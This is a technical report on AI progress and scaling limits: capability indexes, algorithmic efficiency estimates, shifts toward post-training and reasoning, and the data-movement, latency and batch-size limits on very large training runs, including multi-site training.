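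$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

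Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so any relationship between the index and compute comes from the test results.

The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers may publish only flattering scores, which it counters by running its own tests. It also warns that developers may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. Because the index is a single number, it also doesn't show which tasks a model is especially good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and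 worse on one that involved images.

GPT-4 scored 126 in Epoch AI's table in March 2023. At the start of September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The record among models that don't reason this way rose by 6 points a year.

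The evidence for faster progress is good but not uniform. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

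### Capability beside the compute record

The table sets ECI scores beside the available compute figures. For the DeepSeek and Kimi models, these cover pre-training only.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
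| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | No estimate | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Training compute is a poor guide to capability when comparing models from different developers and years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about as high as Grok 4, which came out nine months earlier and was trained with about fifty times as much compute.

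The comparison leaves out the most recent models, where it would be most useful. Seven models, all closed, set new records between GPT-5 and the end of August 2026, and all came out after Epoch AI's published table of compute estimates ends. The record rose by 12.5 points over that period, but outsiders don't know how much training compute grew. Inferring the missing compute figures from benchmark scores would be circular.

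The effect of compute is clearer within one model family. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so their training compute is proportional to their parameter counts. The score rises from 115.4 at 8 billion parameters to 125.5 at 70 billion and 129.0 at 405 billion, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first step and 5 for the second. The fixed amount of text probably explains part of the difference, because the smallest model had far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio and so benefited greatly from extra parameters. The smallest model's score is also uncertain by several points in either direction.

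### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when reaching a given level of performance takes less compute than before. Researchers usually cannot observe this improvement directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from compute alone and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. The remainder also includes the effects of better data and any errors in the compute figures.

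In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted scaling formulas to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and got about sixfold a year. They assumed that

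$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is a model's training compute, $k$ is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated $k$ within three Llama families, so that better algorithms would not distort it, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving in compute is therefore $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

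This result depends heavily on $k$, because if compute adds little capability, more of the progress must come from algorithms. Llama 2 gives $k = 0.20$ and a fourfold yearly improvement, while Llama 3.1 gives $k = 0.12$ and a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

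In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold annual gain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. They divided the growth rate of time horizons by the effect of compute within two model families, then subtracted the growth rate of compute. The studies partly measure different things. The 2024 study covers the period up to 2023 and measures how well models predict text, while benchmarks and time horizons also reflect improvements in post-training.

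The formula from Ho and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how much compute has contributed. On their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year. A fivefold yearly increase in compute would add $0.168 \times \ln 5 = 0.27$ units, and better algorithms would add about 0.30. By this estimate the two contributed about equally, though the uncertainty in $k$ allows very different shares. The estimate also assumes that the most capable models kept up with the fivefold trend in compute, and many did not.

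### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates apply the same multiplier for algorithmic progress to small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before the transformer. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings, because some improvements overlap.

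They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7-fold from moving from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's;
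- 2.6-fold from all the improvements whose effect does not depend on scale.

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements might save only a factor of 20.

The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about scale. When they let the exponents in their formula change over time, the exponents hardly moved, and they judged this kind of progress negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their results support the direction of the effect better than its size. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their 352-fold figure extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, and it is sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale, so better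 settings might narrow the gap.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the contributions of compute and algorithms can't be fully separated, because part of an algorithm's benefit appears only in large training runs. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers keep training the same kind of MoE transformer with ever more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over a dense transformer stays at a factor of two, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

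*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. With less compute, they might have looked for algorithms that work well in small runs. If so, slower growth in compute would reduce algorithmic progress by less than the historical pattern implies.

None of these estimates includes the benefit of tensor or pipeline parallelism. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these techniques make large runs feasible without reducing the FLOP needed for a given performance. Their benefit appears in the compute figures instead.

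### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI trained it across several clusters because no single cluster available to the company was large enough, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). The model cost $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o.

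GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that it performed as well as expected for its training compute. He used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how much additional compute improves a model, and found that GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by at least the amount this estimate implied.

The figures from Ho and colleagues are consistent with this and help explain the disappointment. Ten times the compute should add $0.168 \times \ln 10 = 0.39$ units, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units above GPT-4. But almost two years had passed, and at 0.3 units a year, better algorithms should have added nearly 0.6 more. GPT-4.5 improved roughly as much as extra compute alone would predict, and benefited little from the better methods that had improved other models. Much of the gain from those methods came from training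 models to reason, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 12 ECI points more than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely used less training compute. OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model. Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning methods had made post-training a much better investment than pre-training. In its rough example, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could achieve similar performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

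OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Every experiment takes more compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

Epoch AI regarded this as a temporary exception and expected "GPT-6" to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said this prediction could fail, for example if good data or tasks for reinforcement learning ran short. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra's training compute is unknown, but at MAI-Base-2's rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would pass Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 in less than eight weeks. Astra's run reportedly used more GPUs than that, so the prediction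 was probably right.

### Compute for reinforcement learning and for answers

Until 2024, more training compute nearly always meant more pre-training. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. This changed with reasoning models, which developers train using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models learn to produce the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

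DeepSeek's models show the effect with pre-training held fixed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, the same base model trained to reason, which scored 139.7. An updated version reached 142.0 in May. By the average $k$ from Ho and colleagues, that gain of about 9 points is worth about ten times as much compute. Epoch AI also puts the benefit of reasoning at about tenfold, but calls this a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.

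Gains from post-training took little extra compute at first because post-training was so small. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%. Epoch AI judged that this was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. But it cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would match pre-training in eight months, and the next tenfold increase would raise the total from 200 units to 1,100. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year.

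Reasoning also moves compute from training to use. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. A 500-token answer takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, but writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning first raises the total to about 40 times as much. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the Pro versions scored 2 to 3 points higher on the ECI than the standard versions, although the intervals overlap.

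Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of compute at answer time arrived within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects in its study of the acceleration. The meaning of "training compute" has also become unclear. For example, when a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's figure normally leaves out the compute that went into the large one.

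### Whether scale is still the main driver

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes scale as the dominant factor in AI progress. Consistent with this, Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons rose fairly steadily over about four orders of magnitude of training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. GPT-4.5 also improved as much as expected from its training compute. Some of the largest algorithmic gains may exist only at large scale. Reinforcement learning and experiments also need compute, so GPT-5's smaller final training run does not show that OpenAI could have made it with fewer chips. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, from their efficiency estimates because these models' own training compute understates the compute that went into them.

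People who see falling returns to pre-training can point to developers' choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, o3 scored 0.91 units above GPT-4, and three times the compute would explain only 0.18 of that. Kimi K2, which does not use long reasoning, scored at least as high as GPT-4.5 five months later with about a seventieth of the compute. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* contains a forum estimate that puts this gap at 100 to 200 times. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and considered this a disaster.

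Each further step also takes more compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, repeating the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 by scale alone would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same gain again would take about 2 × 10²⁸.

The evidence better fits a shift in how developers use compute than an end to its benefits. Larger pre-training runs still produced roughly the gains predicted from earlier models, but from late 2024, spending the same money on post-training improved capability more. That advantage shrinks as post-training grows, so the low growth in pre-training after GPT-4 is a poor guide to what developers will do next. Because of the shift, the compute used in the final pre-training run is now a much worse measure of the resources used to develop a model.

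### Time horizons if compute growth slows

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. GPT-4's was about four minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly.

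In their model, the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute $E$, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. If $g$ stands for a growth rate, the model gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = r\,g_E$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of compute on the horizon, and $r$ is the effect of experiments on algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$, then

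$$g_Y = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g$$

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

The delay is longest for the hardest milestones. A horizon two doublings beyond the start of such a slowdown would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it would arrive 42 months late. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

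To test the model, they checked whether $\gamma$ was constant within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single value explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models that had not been trained on the compute-optimal amount of data. But the benefit of compute seemed to decline slightly for the largest models. If that decline is real, slowdowns would do more harm, and the delay for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

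The model's main assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. With human researchers added, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter more, but the model assumes there is no runaway process in which they improve algorithms without more chips. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If AI labour can partly replace extra experiments, the projected delays are too long.

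The derivation also assumes that horizons and compute have grown at constant rates. Since 2024, horizons have grown faster, with a doubling time closer to four months, but there is no sign that the compute of final training runs has accelerated to match. Reasoning methods probably caused much of the change, and a model in which algorithms improve only in step with compute cannot account for such a jump. Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the recent rise in benchmark scores and got a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, whereas the seven-month trend reaches one month only in 2029.

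Researchers also dispute how to calculate the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticizes METR's chart and fits alternative statistical models to the same data.

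## Theoretical limits on the size of a single run

A training run has to finish within months, and beyond a certain size, adding chips no longer makes it finish sooner. Projections of future capability usually overlook this limit and assume that a developer with enough money, power and chips can keep making its runs larger. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates where the limit lies, using a theoretical model because measuring it would take millions of GPUs.

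### The simplified network

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model the network as a stack of $L$ blocks, each of which multiplies its input by two matrices of $d_1$ by $d_2$ numbers. A dense network therefore has $2Ld_1d_2$ parameters. In the MoE version, each block has several experts, each with two matrices of this size, and each token uses one expert. They leave out embeddings, the comparison of tokens in attention, and other operations that make up little of a transformer's arithmetic. They assume a three-month run with 20 training tokens per parameter.

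The GPUs divide this work by data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are no other ways to divide it. GPUs can split a single matrix multiplication only by dividing its tokens or its matrix, and any further division must assign different multiplications to different GPUs. Their program simulates every combination of these methods on a cluster and selects the fastest.

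In the simulation, GPUs never fail, every expert receives the same number of tokens, and most communication happens while the GPUs are calculating. Real clusters do worse in all three respects.

### Why extra chips stop helping

The work in one matrix multiplication is like a cube. Its sides are the height and width of the matrix and the number of tokens, its volume is the amount of arithmetic, and the area of its faces is the amount of data a GPU has to read or write. Cutting the cube into eight smaller cubes, one per GPU, gives each GPU an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. Each GPU then moves twice as much data per operation, and with enough cuts it spends more time moving data than calculating.

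An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so it has to multiply matrices about 900 numbers on each side to stay busy. The network between servers is much slower than memory, so if several H100 servers share a matrix multiplication, each server's part has to involve matrices about 26,400 numbers on each side. GPT-3's largest matrices, at 12,288 by 49,152, contain fewer numbers than one matrix of that size.

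Larger models and larger batches create more work to divide among GPUs. But a larger model also needs more training tokens, and if the batch size doesn't grow as fast as the token count, training takes more updates. These updates can't run in parallel, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. The model's blocks also have to run in order, because each needs the previous block's output.

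### Where utilization starts to fall

For a rough calculation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a dense network with 100 blocks and a batch of four million tokens. On H100 servers with eight GPUs each, their formulas give the following layout:

- Each block is one pipeline stage, which makes 100 stages.
- The pipeline needs about 200 micro-batches to stay full. Each must contain about 590 tokens, or the servers spend too much time reading and writing their own memory. The batch is therefore large enough for 34 copies of the network.
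- With 12.5 trillion parameters, each matrix is large enough for 89 servers to share.

Multiplying these numbers gives about 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million GPUs. At full speed, they perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, the amount needed to train a network of this size. Training a larger network in the same time would take so many servers that each server's piece of the network would be too small.

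The full simulation also gives a threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models, and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for MoE models. The threshold is the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The dense figure is about 40 times the estimated compute of Grok 4.

This threshold limits efficiency, and a developer willing to pay for idle hardware could exceed it. Past that point, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs still do about five times as much work.

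Better connections would also raise the threshold:

| H100 cluster | Dense models (FLOP) | MoE models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast links only among the eight GPUs in a server | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same links, with all delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Fast links among all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links among all GPUs and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

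The paper's main estimate of the limit with specialized interconnects is about 10³⁰ FLOP, between the simulated 4 × 10²⁹ and a simpler estimate of 3 × 10³⁰. A run of that size on H100s would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so cost could limit training runs before bandwidth does.

### The latency barrier

Every operation takes some time, even when there is almost nothing to calculate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for the smallest matrix multiplications on an A100. Sending data between GPUs also takes microseconds, and they allow 9 microseconds for the multiplication and the data transfer together.

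Each block needs two multiplications in the forward pass, and two in the backward pass have to happen in order. (The gradients for the parameters can wait.) With 100 blocks, one update therefore takes at least

$$4 \times 100 \times 9\ \mu\text{s} = 3.6\ \text{ms}$$

Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion updates. With four million tokens each, these cover 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a network with 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The training compute is

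$$6 \times 4.3 \times 10^{14} \times 8.6 \times 10^{15} \approx 2 \times 10^{31}\ \text{FLOP}$$

More GPUs cannot raise this limit, because they don't shorten the sequence of operations. In general, for a batch of $b$ tokens, a training time $t$ and a delay $t_L$ per multiplication, the largest possible run is

$$C_{\max} = 120\left(\frac{b\,t}{80\,L\,t_L}\right)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the number of parameters. It appears squared because a larger network also needs more tokens.

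Reaching this limit would leave most of the GPUs idle. Keeping them busy requires every pipeline stage to process 200 micro-batches per update, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. That takes at least 10.8 ms, three times the minimum. The cluster then makes a third as many updates and can train a network a third as large on a third of the tokens, so the latency limit for efficient training is nine times lower, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

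The barrier is absolute only for a given batch size, depth, delay and training time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that runs could last two to nine months, and nine months would raise the barrier ninefold. However, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* expects run lengths to grow more slowly than in the past, because rapid innovation favours short development cycles. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days, and the largest possible run of that length would be only about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

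Training a smaller network on more text also lowers the barrier, because a run with the same compute then needs more updates. If the batch size and the number of blocks stay the same, training on 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 lowers the barrier by a factor of 25.

### Critical batch size

Doubling the batch size raises all these limits fourfold, so they depend heavily on the largest useful batch size. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the best direction for the next update. Once the estimate is precise enough, adding more tokens to the batch improves the update very little.

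Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the cost with a formula. If $D_{\min}$ is the smallest number of tokens that reaches a certain loss, then a batch of $B$ tokens needs

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. At a quarter of the critical size, training needs 25% more tokens than the minimum and five times the minimum number of updates. At the critical size, it needs twice the minimum of each. At four times the critical size, it needs five times as many tokens but still 1.25 times the minimum number of updates.

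Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of compute. As a model gets better at predicting text, it takes more text to find out how to improve it further, so they expected the critical batch size to rise as the avoidable part of the loss falls. The Chinchilla results suggest that this part shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed that the number of blocks grows at a similar rate, which cancels the benefit of the larger batch.

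Later measurements are more favourable. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models with different batch sizes and amounts of text, and worked out how many tokens it took to reach the same loss at each batch size. They found that the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. Their exponent was 0.46, and a separate study with a different training method had found 0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that most of the growth in critical batch size comes from training on more text.

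In compute-optimal training, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so an exponent of 0.46 in tokens is equivalent to 0.23 in compute. The table shows how much this changes the closed-form limits for dense models. The middle row uses Bergsma's exponent in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas.

| Growth of the batch when compute rises tenfold | Efficient limit on H100 servers (FLOP) | Latency barrier (FLOP) |
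|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (original assumption) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 1.7 times (Bergsma and colleagues) | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 2 × 10³³ |
| 2.1 times (DeepSeek, 2024) | about 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁶ |

A run at the last of these barriers would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. DeepSeek's efficient limit is even higher in the full simulation, at 3 × 10³³ FLOP. But DeepSeek's rule estimates the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also distinguishes the optimal batch size from the critical batch size. The estimate in the middle row has better support, though one of the largest runs in Bergsma's study trained a model with only 3.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens.

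#### Larger batches in practice

The critical batch size also rises during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it in models with one and seven billion parameters and found a similar trend in both. They then retrained the smaller model with a batch size that started small and grew. The retrained model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43% fewer updates.

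The choice of optimizer also affects how well large batches work. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a common version of Adam, and that this advantage persists beyond the critical batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) tested batches of up to 100 million tokens on MoE models with up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW got worse at the largest batch sizes, but Muon and SOAP, another optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole, remained stable and used tokens efficiently, although SOAP first needed changes to stop sudden rises in loss.

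MoE models may tolerate larger batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert processes about three million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The shared parameters, such as those in attention, still process the whole batch, so they don't get this benefit.

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 with 134 million tokens per batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about 37 million for a model with the same compute and sparsity. Microsoft's run shows that training works with a batch this large, but not how many extra tokens it needed as a result.

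### Racks and shorter numbers

The paper simulates hardware up to H100 servers with eight GPUs, but not GB200 racks with 72. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives figures for these racks that can be used in the paper's formulas. A rack computes about 23 times as fast as an H100 server but exchanges data with hardware outside it only nine times as fast. With these figures and the paper's assumptions about batch size and depth, the efficient limit for dense models rises to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the limit for H100 servers.

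This increase comes from the larger group of connected GPUs. If memory bandwidth keeps pace, the limit grows with the fourth power of a server's network bandwidth and falls with the square of its arithmetic speed. Faster chips on the same network lower the limit because they need more data to run at full speed.

Lower precision can raise or lower the efficient limit, depending on how much the data that the GPUs move also shrinks. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the arithmetic speed. If all the data moved also shrinks to 8 bits, the limit rises fourfold. If it stays at 16 bits, the limit falls by a factor of 16, although training is no slower than before. Real 8-bit training lies between these cases, since gradients usually keep more bits. Lower precision doesn't affect the latency barrier, which doesn't depend on arithmetic speed.

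### Assumptions without a test

No published experiment comes close to the conditions at these thresholds. The 12.5-trillion-parameter network in the H100 calculation would be about 125,000 wide, or 17 times as wide as DeepSeek-V3, if its second dimension were four times the first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph based their rule for depth on the models in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, where models with ten times as many parameters had about 1.9 times as many blocks. They found little research on how much performance a wider, shallower model would lose. If it lost none, halving the number of blocks would raise the limits fourfold.

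They also assume that the delay in an exchange doesn't grow with the number of GPUs taking part, which requires a well-designed network. In the sharded training that TorchTitan's developers describe, the delay does grow with that number.

Failures would be much more frequent than today. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a run on 2.4 million GPUs would stop unexpectedly about every 77 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures at this scale to be difficult but probably manageable.

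Large MoE runs already reach only about 18–20% of peak on 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs, far fewer GPUs than the number at which the theoretical model predicts a drop in utilization. Utilization is low partly because these runs send each token to several experts, which requires more communication than the single expert in the simplified network. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to a real run's utilization. They are more useful for showing which quantities matter most at very large scale, above all the ratio of batch size to depth.

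### Training across several sites

A cluster with millions of GPUs may need more power than any single site can get. Data parallelism is the easiest way to spread a run over several sites, because the sites have to exchange gradients only once per update. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings. Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart.

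Epoch AI worked through a much larger example, a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization, these GPUs could train a model with 72 trillion total and 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute of Grok 4.

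Extrapolating from Bergsma's results, Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run needs 1.8 million updates and has about 4.8 seconds for each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. The gradients, at 16 bits per parameter, come to about 1.15 million gigabits, which a connection of 6 million gigabits per second would send in about 190 milliseconds. Each synchronization therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, so even if the GPUs did no computation during that time, synchronization would add less than five days to the run.

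Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks.

The batch size is the weakest part of this example because it is eight times that of MAI-Base-1 and is extrapolated from runs with thousands of times fewer tokens. If the sites could use only 110 million tokens per batch, each update would take about half a second, and synchronization could add up to 46% to the training time. According to Bergsma's formula, training at the critical batch size also takes twice the minimum number of tokens, so the 2,000 trillion tokens would achieve only about as much as 1,000 trillion in small batches. A single site with the same batch size would have the same inefficiency, but it could switch to smaller batches more easily.

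Epoch AI concludes that the difficulty of powering one huge site is unlikely to slow AI scaling much. Utilities often prefer several smaller customers to one huge one, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Splitting a run across sites also has disadvantages, including more points of failure, more complicated software and the need for permits in several states. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build the largest single sites they can and to connect several when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. The analysis assumes that engineers have solved how to coordinate GPUs within each site, and it uses power plants' spare capacity as a rough guide to available power, which the plants' owners have not necessarily agreed to supply.

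### Synchronizing less often

Exchanging gradients after every update is impractical without dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own data. The sites then average their parameter changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to a shared model, from which every site continues. In the original tests, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging every 500 steps would cut the communication time to about ten years, and also sending 4-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would cut it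 to a little over one year. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges different parts of the model at different times so the GPUs can keep training.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo also works when unreliable connections keep some sites from taking part in an exchange, or when sites train on different kinds of text.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens and with over 100 times less communication. But Epoch AI finds in the same research that going from one site to eight hurts performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The two results are compatible because this penalty comes from adding sites to a DiLoCo run, not from replacing data parallelism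 with DiLoCo.

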